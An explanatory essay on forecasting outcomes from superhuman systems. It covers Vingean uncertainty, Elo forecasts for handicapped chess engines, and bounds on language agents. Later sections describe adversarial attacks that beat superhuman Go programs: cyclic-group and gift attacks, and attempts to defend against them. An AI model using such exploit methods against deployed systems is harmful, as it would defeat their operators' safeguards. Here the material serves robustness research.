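# Predicting What a More Capable AI System Will Bring About Without Predicting Its Actions

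## Predicting a property of behaviour without predicting the actions

In a growing number of fields, computer programs outperform the people who oversee them. These overseers usually cannot predict what a program will do next, but they may still be able to say something reliable about its behaviour as a whole, for example that it will win the game, never spend more than the account holds, or fail in fewer than one run in a thousand. Such predictions matter because people must decide whether to use a system before they have seen what it does. The capability gap, meaning the difference in skill between a system and the people or programs that oversee it, prevents them from deciding by checking each of its choices.

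The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt because, he said, nobody could write such a story. The standard illustration today is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than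 any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person with pencil and paper could work through Deep Blue's program line by line and arrive at its exact move. This is true, though it would take too long to be feasible, and the entry allows for it by limiting the principle to prediction without machine aid. The principle is best read as the claim that an observer can't get all of the exact moves with less work than repeating the program's computation.

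Deep Blue's programmers still knew the criterion by which the program chose its moves, so they knew before a game began that it would steer towards positions it could win. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's next action and more sure of the final outcome as the program gets stronger.

### RandomBlue

A forecast of the outcome is more than the sum of the forecasts of the moves, as a thought experiment in the same Arbital entry shows. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. These probabilities can be calibrated without being well informed. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5 per cent, then over many such turns the moves you rated at 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time, which is all that calibration requires. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a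 player that picks each move at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. On any single turn, you have the same expectation about where RandomBlue will move as you had about Deep Blue, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose a game contains ten positions in which only one of 20 legal moves avoids defeat. You cannot tell which one, so you give each move a probability of 5 per cent. Deep Blue searches far ahead and finds the saving move all ten times. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using your probabilities, does so with probability (1/20)¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

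A surprising move should also change your forecast of the game in opposite directions for the two programs. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you than you had expected. It rated that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best, so the most likely explanation is that the move has merits you missed. When RandomBlue surprises you, it has probably picked a move that is as bad as you thought, and you can expect to win sooner.

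The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each conditional on the moves before it. A reasoner who had a probability for every move in every possible line of play could multiply along each line and add up the lines that end in defeat to get the chance of losing. The move probabilities would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so the chance of losing would have to be the same too. You can hold two different answers only because you never do this calculation, which covers far too many lines. Your belief that Deep Blue will win comes from its record and from what you know of how it chooses moves, and you have no way to use that belief to adjust the probabilities of individual moves.

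You lack what philosophers call logical omniscience, the ability to know every consequence of what you already believe. A reasoner who had it would see which move saves the game and put nearly all the probability on that move. RandomBlue, drawing its moves from those probabilities, would then play as well as Deep Blue. An earlier version of the thought experiment, with Kasparov as the opponent, appears in the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). One reader of that essay pointed out that if the forecaster could solve chess, the randomised player would play perfectly too. Another objected that the randomised player makes dreadful moves only if the forecaster has given them too much probability. That is a fair objection for moves the forecaster knows to be dreadful, but a weak player can rule out very few moves with confidence, and the small probabilities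 left on the bad ones add up over a long game.

### Three kinds of envelope

The observer of Deep Blue has a property envelope, a set of behaviours or outcomes that the observer predicts the system will stay within, without predicting which one will occur. "Kasparov wins" is such a set. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, points out that it covers a vast number of final positions but is still testable, because a vast number of other positions would refute it. An envelope is informative only to the extent that it excludes possibilities. As one reader of the essay remarked, being 99.9999 per cent sure that the result will fall in a class containing 99.9999 per cent of all possible results amounts to knowing nothing.

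Deep Blue's expected win is an envelope of the first kind, an outcome that the observer expects. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you are confident that you will arrive. You need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. A driver with the same skill and knowledge who wanted you to miss the flight would make sure that you did. This kind of envelope therefore depends on both the system's aim and its competence.

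Some readers thought this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One observed that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, but not when the heating will switch on or off, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The temperature is steady because the thermostat selects its actions to keep it so. That seems right, and it makes the predictability less mysterious, but an observer still has to know the same things to make the prediction. Another reader offered the example of a pinball, whose path nobody can calculate but which everybody expects to end in the hole at the bottom. A third reader noticed that this comparison is weaker. You can derive that the ball will reach the bottom from the probabilities for each bounce, but you cannot derive that Kasparov will win from your probabilities for each of his moves, because you also need to know that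 he is trying to win.

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how anyone could know the aim of a system that was trained rather than written by hand. Their essay concerns what they call the prediction problem, the problem of telling whether the results of running a system will fall inside some target set. They argue that appealing to the system's goals doesn't solve it. If a "goal" is a summary of what the system tends to do, the appeal is circular. If it is something the system picked up in training, we may be wrong about what it picked up. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may start painting the ground red once it is outside with a pot of paint. Only a goal that engineers had built in by hand would settle the question, and they regard such goals as a fantasy for the systems now in prospect. Deep Blue did have a goal of this kind. Its builders wrote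 the search themselves, which is a large part of why they could be so sure of its aim. The objection seriously weakens expected-outcome envelopes for trained systems, and leaves a track record, such as a chess rating, as the main substitute for knowing the aim.

The second kind of envelope is a limit that the system never crosses. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play but, as Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, does know that the program will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can be confident of this because none of the program's outputs can upset the board, and this would be true even if the program were trying to lose. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from chemistry, where we can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent will not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. A limit can also depend on the system's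 own restraint, as when an agent has access to an account and refrains from emptying it. In that case, the prediction depends on the system's aims.

Limits of this kind matter most when a designer must approve a successor program more capable than the designer. According to Arbital, the successor's actions should then appear only inside quantifiers. The designer shows that every action meeting some condition preserves the property, without predicting which action the successor will take. Machine-checked proofs apply the same idea to mathematical results.

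With the third kind, the observer accepts that the system will sometimes fail and claims only an upper bound on how often. The observer counts the failures in a number of runs and calculates how high the true failure rate could be, given that count. The calculation doesn't depend on why the system acts or how intelligent it is, so it applies equally to a coin, a valve or a trading program. But the bound holds for later runs only if they resemble the counted ones. The robot in the labyrinth, for example, would have had no failures until the day it got the paint. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations used to establish a bound and those in which people rely on it.

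### Where the idea stops

Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. It does not apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where there is nothing left to be uncertain about. A person who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw, and no program, however intelligent, can be superhuman at the game.

At the other end, the observer does not know what the options are. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. The classic cause is greater intelligence, but a program less competent than a person may also surprise people by searching possibilities that they handle badly, so surprising behaviour is poor evidence of skill. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts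 that the observer does not know. For example, someone in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

This is a bigger problem for claims about limits than for predictions of outcomes. The passenger can expect to reach the airport without knowing the streets, but anyone who claims a limit has to rule out every way past it, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky again uses the example of noughts and crosses. A program confined to the grid can be contained, unless it can switch its transistors to make a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but the point about method is sound. A limit based on a list of the strategies one can imagine fails if the list leaves out one that works. A limit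 based on a channel that every strategy must pass through is stronger, as long as there is no second channel.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), which might seem to rule out such a bound, proves less than it appears to. The argument is that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and is known to have no general solution. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

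Their own, more ambitious argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can know with certainty the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. A simple procedure that predicted whether the system's behaviour would stay in the target set would give the system that knowledge, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. They support the premise with intuition and offer no proof. Even if the premise is granted, the conclusion applies only to bounds that depend on what the system decides. If a chess program could work out that it will never upset the board, for example, that result would not help it choose a move.

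### Language agents

These questions are now most pressing for language agents. A language agent is a language model that acts over many steps by making tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs such as a payment service or a database. It chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. An agent asked to refund a customer might look up the order, read the shop's rules, find that the delivery date is missing, query the courier, and then send the payment. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and passes the results back.

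AI agents now complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the working time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR post from November 2026, describes the capabilities of public models as getting harder to measure. A 16-hour task would take a human expert two working days, so an overseer might have a lot to go through when checking an agent's run step by step.

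The horizon is a small example of an expected outcome, and it shows how little one can say about failures. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent takes or how long one can safely leave it alone, and it does not show which tasks will go wrong. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, varied in its success on only about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at roughly another third and always failed at the rest. METR publishes no horizon for 99 per cent reliability because an accurate figure would need many more tasks, and very short ones, but people may accept nothing less than 99 per cent when an agent makes payments or deletes files.

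An agent also lacks most of what made Deep Blue easy to bound. Its aims come out of training, a tool call can carry almost any text, and the environment answers back in ways that nobody has tabulated. Chess ratings, statistical tests, run-time monitors and proofs all yield bounds of some kind on such a system or on simpler ones, and four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. What exactly does the bound cover?
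2. On what evidence does it rest?
3. Which assumption carries the evidence over to the next case?
4. What happens to the bound as the capability gap grows?

The prediction that Deep Blue will win concerns the result of a game. It is based on the program's design and record, and it assumes that the program will keep playing to win under the rules of chess. A wider capability gap makes this prediction more certain. The prediction that the program will not upset the board is based on its wiring, and it assumes that moves are the program's only output. A wider gap doesn't affect this prediction if that assumption is true, but if there is another output, a more capable program is more likely to find it.

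## Chess engines that give up a piece: forecasting results from ratings

Most people who expect a strong chess program to win are relying on its rating. Chess organisations use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which every player has a number and the difference between two numbers gives a forecast. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, that player's expected score is

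E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten points for every one the opponent scores. After each game the organisation adjusts both ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so players who beat the forecast go up.

The formula uses only past results, so someone who can't tell a good move from a bad one can use it as well as a grandmaster can. It would soon rate Deep Blue above RandomBlue. But it assumes that a single number describes a player's strength. If Anna is 100 points above Boris, and Boris is 100 above Clara, Anna should score 0.76 against Clara, whatever their styles of play.

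When the rating lead is very large, the forecast can't be checked in practice. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, used ratings to estimate the chance of beating Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. The result was one in 1.3 million, but titotal thought the true figure was probably lower, and close to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. Checking this would take millions of games, which nobody will play. The formula also can't give a finite rating to a player who wins every game, because no finite lead gives an expected score of exactly 1.

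Chess players have long evened out lopsided games by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Both sides then win some games, so the results become informative again.

### Thirty-one games without a rook

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players gathered at the Jerusalem Club in Israel to play online against Leela, the engine of the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. In most of the games, Leela started without a rook. The players had a classical time limit of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. The event offered players prize money for wins and draws.

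According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. It won through complicated tactics that masters can usually spot given enough time. Every player who beat it scored at least 97 per cent on Stockfish's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored 90 to 92 per cent lost.

Leela therefore scored 22 points out of 31, or 0.71, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player's performance rating is the rating at which the formula would have predicted their actual score. A score of 0.71 corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points, so Leela's performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321. The formula predicts 22 points for a player with this rating, but that is no evidence for the formula, because the rating was calculated from the score. Any other score between 0 and 31 would have produced a rating that fitted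 it just as well.

Testing Leela's rating of 2321 requires using it to forecast results. Seventeen of the games were against players with some kind of master's title, and Leela won 9 of them, drew 5 and lost 3. Leela Chess Zero gives a performance rating of 2417 for these games, which implies that the opponents' ratings averaged about 2290. A player rated 2321 should score about 0.55 points per game against them, or a little over 9 points in total. Leela scored 11.5 points, or 0.68 per game. The standard error of an average over 17 such games is about 0.09, so Leela beat the forecast by roughly one and a half standard errors. Chance alone would produce a miss of that size about one time in six.

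This test is too lenient, because the 17 games are among the 31 that produced the rating. A fairer test forecasts the 17 games using a rating calculated from the other 14. Leela scored 10.5 out of 14 against untitled players, whose ratings averaged about 2020, which gives it a rating of about 2210. At that rating, it should have scored only 0.39 points per game against the titled players, or between 6 and 7 points in total. Leela scored well above this, but a rating based on 14 games is uncertain by about 90 points, and allowing for that, the miss is a little under two standard errors.

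All 31 games together place Leela's rating between roughly 2210 and 2430, so Leela without a rook is a match for a good club player at classical time limits. But 31 games are too few to show whether one rating describes its strength against everyone. Cutting the standard error from 0.09 to 0.03 would take nine times as many games against titled players, or about 150.

A single rating for Leela may not be enough to forecast its results. The Leela Chess Zero project says these bots normally perform better against stronger opponents, because Leela's search assumes an opponent good enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger players decline. The Jerusalem results don't show this pattern of draws, though the numbers are small: titled players drew 5 of 17 games and the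 others drew 3 of 14. The players' ages are another possible reason for Leela to perform better against higher-rated opponents. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If most of these young players were untitled, Leela's untitled opponents were stronger than their ratings indicated.

### The clock and the rating list

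A change in the time limit had a much larger effect than any of this. In blitz, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela had played 59 games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its classical figure. A forecast based on the blitz rating would have given Leela between 30 and 31 points out of 31 in Jerusalem, where it scored 22. Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so the main difference was how long the humans could think.

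Awonder Liang's match in December 2024 against Leela, which played without a knight, shows the same effect for a single grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) records that Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. In the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds, he drew four and lost six. In the other four, he won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played eight games at knight odds with a classical time limit. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a score of 4–3 to Benjamin before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match.

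The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that blitz games prove nothing, because people blunder too easily at that speed. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, replied that one should expect a bot's rating to be several hundred points lower at long time limits. The 600-point gap at rook odds supports this reasonable correction, but people had to play slow games to measure that gap, and it could be different for another handicap.

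The table gives the project's estimates of the rating at which a human would score 50 per cent against Leela.

| Handicap | Time limit for the human | Break-even rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 | 5 games, performance rating 1743 |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 | 31 games, performance rating 2321 |
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 | 2 wins for Leela in Jerusalem, and earlier matches |
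| Rook | Blitz | About 2900 | 59 games against top grandmasters |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | About 2800 on Lichess | More than 400 games |

Some of these figures involve a good deal of judgement. The figure for two knights is well above the measured 1743 because three of the five games were against underrated children of 12 or 13. Leela Chess Zero treats a win over the strongest international master in Jerusalem as confirming the 2600 figure for knight odds, but a single win is consistent with a wide range of ratings.

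The last row uses ratings from the chess website Lichess, and the choice of rating list matters. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot took over 86 per cent of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, succeeded. He won by 20 points to 14 after falling behind on the first day.

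Kaufman calculated the bot's performance rating at the slower limit from its opponents' ratings on several lists. For the same games, it was 2582 using the blitz ratings of FIDE (the international chess federation), 2860 using those of the website Lichess, and 3036 using those of the website Chess.com. Xiong's ratings on these lists were just over 2700, 2850 and 3200. His expected score against the bot was therefore about 0.66, 0.49 or 0.72, depending on the list, and he actually scored 0.59.

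Kaufman set more detailed conditions for the next challenge, in which Leela gives up both knights. Players had exactly three minutes, with no extra time per move, and two minutes plus a second per move no longer counted as equivalent. The winner needed at least ten wins, not counting any that came from an engine crash. Kaufman expected that winning would probably take a player of Xiong's class.

### Limits set by intuition

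According to Leela Chess Zero, the answer to whether a master with an extra rook could beat a superhuman engine in classical chess was for decades "an obvious 'yes'". Experiments seemed to support the idea that engines had such limits. In 2023, titotal played Stockfish at its maximum strength on Lichess, with various pieces removed. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one out of ten. With two bishops removed, the results were about even. With one rook removed, Stockfish was much harder to beat. Titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win.

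The blogger was answering the argument that people "cannot expect to win against a superior opponent", and concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. Some imbalances will. For example, a player with only a king can't win at chess, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. This limit follows from the rules and so applies to every engine, whereas the limit at queen odds is based on watching one engine play one amateur.

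This had changed by late 2025, when a human needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2400, to break even in blitz against the version of Leela trained to play without a queen. The conditions differ, since titotal does not mention playing against a blitz clock. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to this bot in blitz but beats it when he has more time. Subtracting 600 points for the clock, which is the gap found at rook odds, still leaves a break-even rating of around 1800, far above titotal's 1100.

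The difference lies largely in what the engine assumes about its opponent. Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the strongest replies, so this method does little to help it choose moves that a human will find difficult. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, describes how the Leela developers took a strong existing network and had it play between 100,000 and 500,000 games with a piece missing, against networks trained to imitate human players. This teaches it which replies people tend to miss. The developers also changed the search. In an ordinary search, the engine finds better replies for the opponent as it looks deeper, so it stops setting traps. With search contempt, the engine keeps its first estimate of how a human would reply, so it keeps looking for positions in which humans go wrong.

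Experts' expectations also lagged behind the engines' progress. Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, won only 3 and drew 8 of 21 games at knight odds against grandmasters, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. At the same time limit, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses for a specialised network in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

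In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an earlier version of Leela at knight odds. Another grandmaster, Matthew Sadler, lists the principles Navara followed, which included exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position simple. Navara even shortened the time limit during the match to give Leela a better chance. A little over a year later, Hikaru Nakamura scored only 2 points in 16 blitz games at knight odds. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) notes that other players from the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 per cent of the points in 80 games, and suggests that rook odds would be "pretty competitive" for Nakamura. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, also by Kaufman, reports that Nakamura then lost the match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, although he had White in 8 of the 14 games. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.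 Part of the explanation is that Kaufman had upgraded the hardware in the meantime.

Most of these accounts come from people who work on the bots and tend to write about their successes, so they probably exaggerate how often people underestimate the bots. Benjamin's match shows that a strong human with plenty of time could still compete at knight odds. But these errors all arose because people judged what was possible with a missing piece from the best play they had seen, before anyone had trained an engine to play that way. An upper limit set like this can fail as soon as somebody trains one, even if the rules and the human players stay the same.

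The upgrades also complicate the ratings. Kaufman reports that search contempt, introduced in February 2025, made the bots much stronger, and that a new network in December 2025 added about 50 points at queen odds in tests against other bots. A record of 100,000 games therefore combines results from several versions of different strengths under one name.

### Ratings for language models

To forecast from a rating, you need a fixed game, a clear result and a stable pool of opponents. Chess nearly meets all three conditions, but even there a longer time limit for the humans lowered the bot's rating by 600 points. A language agent that handles refunds has no fixed game, because its instructions, its tools and the customers' requests all change. People may dispute the result, for instance if the agent pays the right amount but skips a required check. The agent also has no opponents in the usual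 sense.

A chess system's rating can depend heavily on one component. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes Queen, a Princeton model rated 2697 that chooses a move and explains it in words. Queen contains a network taken from Leela, which is rated 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The Elo formula gives no finite rating for a score of zero, so the 514 must depend on something besides those results and is best read as "very weak". The 2697 rating applies to the whole system, just as an agent's track record applies to the model together with its scaffold and tools. Replacing any one of these may invalidate the track record.

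People rate language models by pairwise comparison. On the website launched as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators fit ratings to the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo's formula. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its reply about 64 per cent of the time. This forecast is useful to somebody choosing a chatbot, so long as the requests and the readers resemble those on the site.

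A model's rating doesn't predict how often its replies are right. Voters may be unable to check an answer. Length and formatting also sway them, so in 2024 the operators began publishing ratings that adjust for these features. More fundamentally, the ratings are only relative. Adding 500 points to every model wouldn't change any forecast, and a model could rank first while failing at half of what people ask. Such ratings therefore can't support a claim that an agent fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. Comparing two replies also doesn't show voters what either model would do over 30 tool calls with access to a bank account.

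The relative scale is the easier problem to solve. Evaluators can replace opponents with tasks, give each task a difficulty, and fit the same kind of curve to an agent's successes and failures. METR's time horizons come from such a curve, which gives an actual success rate for tasks of a given length. But the curve is hard to check near 100 per cent, as is the chess forecast of one in 1.3 million.

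A rating is an average over the opponents or tasks a system has happened to meet. It can stay high even when the system cannot handle a certain style of play, if nobody in the pool has tried that style. This is how top-rated Go programs came to lose to an attacker that amateurs can beat.

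## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak attacker

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, plays better than any person. Its neural network learned through self-play, meaning games against itself. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. KataGo then looks ahead along those moves. Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits make it play better.

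There were good reasons to expect such a program to have no easily exploited weakness. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit, and training should already have exposed any simple trick. People had also played against KataGo since 2019 without, as far as anyone knows, finding one.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched by machine for a way to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They had a new program, which started with random weights, play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest network. This attacker could run any position through KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely reply, but it could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so training pushed it towards whatever beat this particular opponent.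 Because a program that always loses learns slowly, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against that version.

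They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attacker, whose training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search and 95.7 per cent at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original program, which lacked the passing rule, it won 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the 72 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Deeper search clearly helps KataGo, but it still lost most games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

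The attacker wins because KataGo misjudges one kind of shape. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop, then closes in on it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In an interview published by the website Go Magic in March 2026, David Wu explained that the usual rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe fail when the group forms a loop. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges loops, though nobody is entirely sure why networks do this.

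People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Three players that no rating can rank

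The attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it. This produces a circle:

| Player | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A: the attacker | B | C |
| B: KataGo | C | A |
| C: a human amateur | A | B |

Elo ratings cannot fit all three match-ups, because the attacker's rating would have to be higher than KataGo's, KataGo's higher than the amateur's, and the amateur's higher than the attacker's. Forecasts based on such ratings go badly wrong. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. If KataGo leads the amateur by at least as much, the attacker leads the amateur by more than 1,200. The amateur should then win fewer than one game in a thousand against the attacker, but is in fact the favourite.

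Some researchers had argued that such circles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. That may be true when all the players are trying to play well, but the attacker was under no pressure to do so.

A rating is still a good summary of how KataGo does on average. Suppose that opponent o turns up in a share p(o) of KataGo's games, and that KataGo wins a share w(o) of its games against that opponent. Its overall win rate is then

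W = Σ p(o) · w(o)

while its worst case is the smallest w(o) for any possible opponent. Say KataGo wins 99.9 per cent of its games against ordinary players and 2.7 per cent against the attacker. If the attacker turns up in one game in 1,000, KataGo still wins 99.8 per cent overall, and anyone watching the average would hardly notice. If word gets round and every opponent copies the attacker, KataGo wins 2.7 per cent. Its skill against each opponent is the same as before, and only the shares p(o) have changed.

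A forecast of outcomes therefore applies to a population of opponents, and it stops applying when someone searches for an opponent that beats the program. The searcher chooses an opponent for its results, so you can no longer infer anything about the next opponent from the mix of past ones.

The worst case is also much harder to establish than the average. Finding a successful attacker shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search shows very little, because Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions and nobody can try every way of playing them.

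### Defences against the last attack

Wu began to patch the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a loop. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against a patched network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

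Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each finished defence. The first was Wu's patch, which by then included many more positions. For the second, they had KataGo and an attacker take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network works outwards from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the results. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

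| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (gift attack) |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

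The 56 per cent win rate matters most because the May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attackers that beat its predecessor. That predecessor was already superhuman at 64 visits, and the May 2024 network was using about a thousand times as many. The new attacker won with a larger, more elongated loop. People find such variations similar and about equally easy to deal with.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Finding the attack took only 6 per cent as much computing as training the victim. The attack does not involve loops, so a defence against every possible loop would not have stopped it.

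The nine rounds of training did make the program harder to beat. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to each of the earlier attackers, and the new attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Both papers leave open the possibility that a much larger training programme of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing. If so, it would support a forecast such as "no attacker that uses less than this much computing wins more than one game in ten". Nine rounds were not enough to support a forecast like that, since an attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

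### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks do better against the old attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But Ju, Wu and colleagues measured this on 24 games played by Wang and colleagues' original attacker and did not train a new attacker against their network. KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training would also have looked safe if tested only against old attackers.

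Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, because he has added so many examples by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops vary in size, in the empty points they enclose and in the fights around them, which creates far more combinations than anyone can supply as examples. In the summer of 2026, KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. These are improvements in average play, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to a loop, so someone would have to train a new attacker to find out whether the worst case has improved.

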